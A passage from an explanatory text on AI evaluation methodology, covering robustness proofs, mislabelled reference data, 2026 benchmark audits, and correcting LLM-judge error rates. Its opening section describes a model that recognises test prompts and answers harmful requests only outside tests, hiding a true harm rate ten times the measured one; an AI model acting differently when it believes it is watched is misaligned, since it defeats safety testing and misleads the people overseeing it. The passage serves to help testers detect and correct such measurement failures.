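Language models can do something similar without being programmed to. Test prompts often have features that real requests lack, such as an implausibly neat scenario or invented company names. If a model has learned to associate these features with tests, it may refuse a request that it would answer in real use.

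Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests in use, but to none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of the test prompts, testers will measure a rate of about 0.2%. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 0.31%, so the test looks precise even though the true rate is ten times the measured one. Adding more prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 0.2%.

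Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested by building test prompts from real conversations. They can also compare the test result with a sample of the model's answers in actual use. If the model answers similar requests very differently in the two settings, the test result isn't a sound basis for a safety claim.

### What a robustness proof adds

Testing checks individual inputs, whereas a formal robustness proof covers every input within a small distance of a given one. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes the basic form, called local robustness. For an input x and a distance δ, the proof shows that

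if the distance between x and x′ is less than δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x

A program such as Marabou treats the network's calculations as mathematical constraints and searches for an x′ that breaks this rule. It either finds one, which developers can use for retraining, or proves that none exists. If none exists, an attacker who can change the input only by less than δ can't change the label. Testing can't prove this because the region contains too many inputs to try.

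Engineers can also prove a weaker property that covers only the most dangerous mistake. The Centre's example is a network that predicts whether a driver's reactions will be slow, medium or fast. A proof might show that no input near a given one gets a particular wrong label, even if the network might confuse the other two labels.

A robustness proof doesn't show that the original label was right. If the network misses a pedestrian in image x, the proof shows that it also misses her in every similar image.

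The regions are also small. Suppose an image has a million pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.001, which nobody would notice, gives a Euclidean distance of 1 from the original. If the pedestrian takes a step and 10,000 pixels change by 0.3 each, the distance is 30. A proof for δ = 2 would cover the noise but not the step. The Centre describes a method, DeepSafe, that verifies larger regions by grouping similar inputs with the same label, but these regions still cover only part of the images a car's camera might capture.

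Testers still need sampling to estimate what share of real inputs the proofs cover. They could draw 2,995 pedestrian images at random from one source and check that the network finds the pedestrian in each image and provably does so throughout the region around it. If every image passes, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of pedestrian images from that source would pass too. Small changes by an attacker can't make the network miss a pedestrian within those regions, but testers know no more than before about whether it would find a pedestrian in snow.

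## Errors in the reference values

The calculations so far assume that every reference value is correct. If the hazard is rare, a few wrong labels can distort a measured rate far more than a small test set would, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this error.

### How a few wrong labels halve recall

Suppose a perfect filter screens 10,000 requests and flags exactly the 100 harmful ones. Annotators label 99% of the 9,900 harmless requests correctly but label the other 99 as harmful, so the test set has 199 reference positives. The filter flags 100 of them, so testers measure a recall of 100 / 199, or 50%. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 57%, far below the true recall of 100%.

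The opposite mistake does much less damage. If annotators label 1% of the harmful requests harmless, only one label is wrong. The perfect filter still has 100% recall, with one false alarm among the 9,901 requests labeled harmless.

The 99 wrong labels have less effect when there are more real positives. The table shows the recall that testers would measure for a perfect filter if annotators mislabelled 1% of harmless requests.

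| Share of requests that are harmful | Measured recall of a perfect filter |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

The original filter, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, would flag about 2 of the 99 mislabelled requests if its mistakes were independent of the annotators'. Its measured recall would fall to 92 / 199, or 46%. Its false positive rate would still be 2% and its precision would rise slightly, from 31% to 32%, so the testers would see no sign of a problem in either figure.

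But filters and annotators often make the same mistakes. If the 99 requests are chemistry homework that sounds like weapons research, the filter might flag all of them. Half of its 198 false alarms would then count as hits, giving a recall of 189 / 199, or 95%, and a precision of 66%, both higher than the true figures. On these labels, the original filter would have a higher recall than the perfect one, 95% to 50%, because it makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

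Harmless requests mislabelled as harmful are fairly easy to correct, because testers can have a second person recheck the 199 requests labelled harmful, which make up 2% of the test set. It is much harder to find harmful requests among the 9,801 labelled harmless.

### Hazards that the annotators missed too

Now suppose that 150 of the 10,000 requests are harmful, but 50 of them use slang that neither the annotators nor the filter recognize. The annotators label the other 100 harmful, and the filter flags 90 of those. The measured recall is 90%, while the true recall is 90 / 150, or 60%. The 50 requests in slang count as true negatives, so they slightly raise the filter's measured specificity.

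A larger test set of the same kind would have the same gap. Developers often recheck the cases where the system and the label disagree, because mistakes are easiest to find there. This rechecking can't uncover the 50 requests either, since the filter and the annotators agree on them.

Testers can instead have reviewers who know the slang check a random sample of the 9,702 requests that both the filter and the annotators considered harmless. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five of the missed requests. If the reviewers find five, the 95% interval for the total missed is about 21 to 113, which corresponds to a recall between 42% and 75% for the filter. This range is wide, but it still shows that the measured 90% is too high.

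Reference values for object detection also contain errors. In *ObjectLab*, Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023) distinguish three mistakes that annotators make: they overlook an object, draw its box badly, or give it the wrong class. Their software looks for all three by comparing the labels with the predictions of a detector that never saw the image in training. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, it found a fire hydrant that the annotators had overlooked and the detector had reported with a confidence of 0.998.

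The software looks for overlooked objects only among predictions with a confidence above 0.95, so it can't find a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector missed, or one whom the detector reported with a confidence of 0.6. It is likely to miss people in dark clothing at night, since annotators and detectors usually look at the same image. Annotators could find more of these people by using lidar scans or later video frames in which they have walked under a street lamp.

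### Benchmark audits in 2026

Benchmarks are public test sets that developers use to compare models. Some of the best-known ones turned out to have a large share of faulty reference values.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. A model is given a description of the problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests determine whether the fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most often, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentions. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

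OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models may have been running out of problems they could pass.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. The faulty tests lowered scores and the memorized solutions raised them, so a score of 80.9% is weak evidence of how well a model would fix new bugs. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench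 Pro instead.

The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong fixes, because OpenAI reviewed problems that models often failed, and models would pass problems with such tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, considered 200 of the tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers considered 249 broken (34.1%). This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the issue named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agents' review.

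OpenAI gives no corrected scores, but the best pass rate, which had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, is suspiciously high. The engineers found flaws in about 25% of the tasks, and these flaws would mainly make correct fixes fail. A model that solved every task as described, but couldn't guess or remember the hidden requirements, would therefore score about 75%.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure of 30% may be higher mostly because it includes tasks that accept incomplete fixes, which are broken but still solvable. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts fall to 23% and 25%.

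FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organization Epoch AI, needed even more corrections. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. A month earlier, Epoch had reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

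Epoch doesn't say how much the June update changed each model's score, but a simple calculation illustrates the possible effect. If a third of the reference answers are wrong and models never match the wrong answers by chance, a model that solves 9% of the problems scores 6%, and one that solves 90% scores 60%. The models' ranking stays the same, but better models lose more points. Errors that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore hide much of the later progress.

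The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two earlier corrections, from January 2026. The set had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points. One correction fixed the grading program and gave five model versions credit for answers it had wrongly rejected. The other fixed an error in a problem statement, and Epoch then gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Both had also gained from the grading fix, so the two corrections could have raised each of their scores by about 4 points.

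Expert review had not prevented these errors. Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random sample of the problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an error, but if the definitions are the same, the second review found only about an eighth of the errors.

### Language models as judges

Checking outputs by hand is slow, so many developers use a language model as a judge. The judge classifies each output, for example as harmful or not, and its label replaces the reference value.

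The judge makes mistakes of its own. To measure them, developers have people label a sample of outputs, called the calibration set, and fill in a confusion matrix with the human labels as the reference and the judge's verdicts as the predictions. Suppose the judge has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it calls 8% of a model's outputs harmful. If the true share is t, the judge correctly flags 0.90 × t of all outputs and wrongly flags 0.05 × (1 − t). In general,

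observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%. Of 10,000 outputs, about 353 are harmful, and the judge flags 318 of them. It also flags 482 harmless outputs, for a total of 800. The uncorrected rate of 8% is more than double the true rate.

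Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges that mark answers right or wrong. It also gives a confidence interval and a method for dividing the human labels between the two classes to make the interval as short as possible.

When harmful outputs are rare, developers should put most of the labelling effort into harmless outputs. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the judge's specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1.1 points, while the same error in its recall changes it by only 0.04 points.

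### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable if the judge is close to guessing. If the judge has a recall of 55% and a specificity of 50%, the correction's denominator is 0.05, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the result. If recall and specificity add up to 100%, the judge flags the same share of harmful and harmless outputs, and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its analysis of the formula and assumes that the calibration and test sets are independent samples.

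Even a good judge needs a large calibration set. The table shows the corrected rate for the judge above, accounting only for uncertainty in its specificity.

| Harmless outputs in the calibration set | 95% interval for specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91.0% to 97.3% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 2,000 | 94.0% to 95.9% | 2.3% to 4.5% |

With 200 harmless outputs, all of the judge's flags could be false alarms. At a specificity of 91.0%, the formula gives a negative rate, because the judge would flag 9% of the outputs if none were harmful, but it flagged only 8%.

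*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On the calibration set, the judge had a recall of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The researchers corrected the rate of similar pairs for the judge's errors and set negative results to zero. To get an interval for the corrected rate, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for recall and specificity and a new random sample from the 82 papers, with repeats allowed. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

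This method fails when the measured rate is 100%, as does the simpler textbook formula for an interval. If the judge had raised no false alarms on the calibration set, every repetition would use a specificity of 100%.

The researchers also had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. This assumption is riskier when developers use one calibration for several models. Suppose another model also gives harmful outputs 3.5% of the time, but its writing style lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 92%. The judge flags 10.9% of that model's outputs, and correcting with the old specificity gives 6.9%, which makes the model look about twice as harmful as the first.

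*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers PPI++, a method that doesn't divide by the judge's quality:

true rate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on the test set − judge's rate on the calibration set)

For example, people label 1,000 of a model's outputs and find 4.0% of them harmful, while the judge flags 8.5% of the same outputs and 8.0% of the full test set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.0 + (8.0 − 8.5) = 3.5%. λ is the weight on the difference between the judge's two rates, and developers choose it to reduce the variance of the estimate. If the judge is guessing, λ should be near zero, so that the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

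PPI++ needs human labels for a representative sample of each model's outputs, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula can reuse one calibration for many models if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. For a leaderboard of fifty models, the reduction in labeling may justify making that assumption. It is better to base a safety claim about one model on labels for that model's own outputs.

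Neither method removes errors in the human labels. If the people labelling the calibration set call 1% of harmless outputs harmful, the judge's measured recall falls from 90% to 72%, and the corrected rate rises from 3.5% to 4.5%, which is the share of outputs that people would have labelled harmful, including their mistakes.

### Reference instruments with errors of their own

A measured distance also combines the system's error with the error of the reference. If the two are independent and average zero, their mean squares add up:

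measured RMS² = system RMS² + reference RMS²

If a warehouse robot's position has a root mean square (RMS) error of 3 cm and the reference positions from ceiling cameras have an RMS error of 4 cm, testers measure an error of √(9 + 16) = 5 cm. If the cameras' error were only 0.5 cm, testers would measure 3.04 cm and could ignore the difference.

Testers who know the cameras' error can subtract its square from the square of the measured error. If the measured error is 5 cm and the cameras' error is 4 cm, the robot's error is √(25 − 16) = 3 cm. But if the cameras' error is actually 4.5 cm, the robot's error is only 2.2 cm. The larger the reference error, the more the result depends on knowing it exactly.

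The errors may also not be independent. If the robot and the cameras both use a floor plan that is shifted by 10 cm, both will give positions that are 10 cm off in the same direction, and the measured distance between the two positions will be zero.

Averaging can hide some of the reference error, but a limit on individual errors can't be verified if it is smaller than the reference instrument's error. Suppose a robot has to stay within 10 cm of its estimated position, and the reference cameras can be off by up to 2 cm. A measured distance of 8 cm or less shows that the robot met the limit, and one above 12 cm shows that it didn't. Anything in between is inconclusive. If the limit were 1 cm, even a measured distance of zero would be inconclusive, because the true distance could be 2 cm.

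People usually draw the reference boxes for object detectors. If an annotator draws a pedestrian's 0.5 m wide box 10 cm too far to one side, a perfect detector's box has an overlap (IoU) of only 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 with it. Testers who require an IoU of at least 0.7 would count this as both a miss and a false detection. In one of Tkachenko and colleagues' examples from COCO, the annotators had outlined only half of a dining table, so a perfect box would have an IoU of about 0.5 with theirs. The recorded paths used to score predictions also contain position errors, and they show only one of the possible futures.

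### When annotators disagree

Some requests have no clearly correct label. A question about how nerve agents affect the body might come from a nurse or a poisoner, and careful annotators who follow the same policy can disagree about how to label it. Developers usually take a majority vote, so a 3 to 2 split produces the same label as a unanimous decision.

Testers can keep the individual votes and report a range instead. Suppose five annotators agree that 80 requests are harmful and disagree about another 60, and the filter flags 76 of the 80 and 24 of the 60.

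| How testers count the 60 disputed requests | Recall |
|---|---|
| As harmless | 76 / 80 = 95% |
| As harmful | 100 / 140 = 71% |

The range of 71% to 95% comes from the labels, and adding more requests of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. Recall could also fall outside this range. If only the disputed requests that the filter let through were harmful, recall would be 76 / 116, or 66%.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a good example of how to report disagreement between reviewers. The company published both the agents' and the engineers' counts, so readers can see how much the counts depend on the reviewer.

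How testers should handle a wide range depends on its cause. If annotators were careless, a second look at the disputed cases will resolve most of them. If the policy is vague, adding annotators will only measure the disagreement more precisely, so the developers have to rewrite the policy. A filter that must reach 90% recall would pass under one reading of the disputed requests and fail under the other, so the team should choose the reading before seeing the scores.
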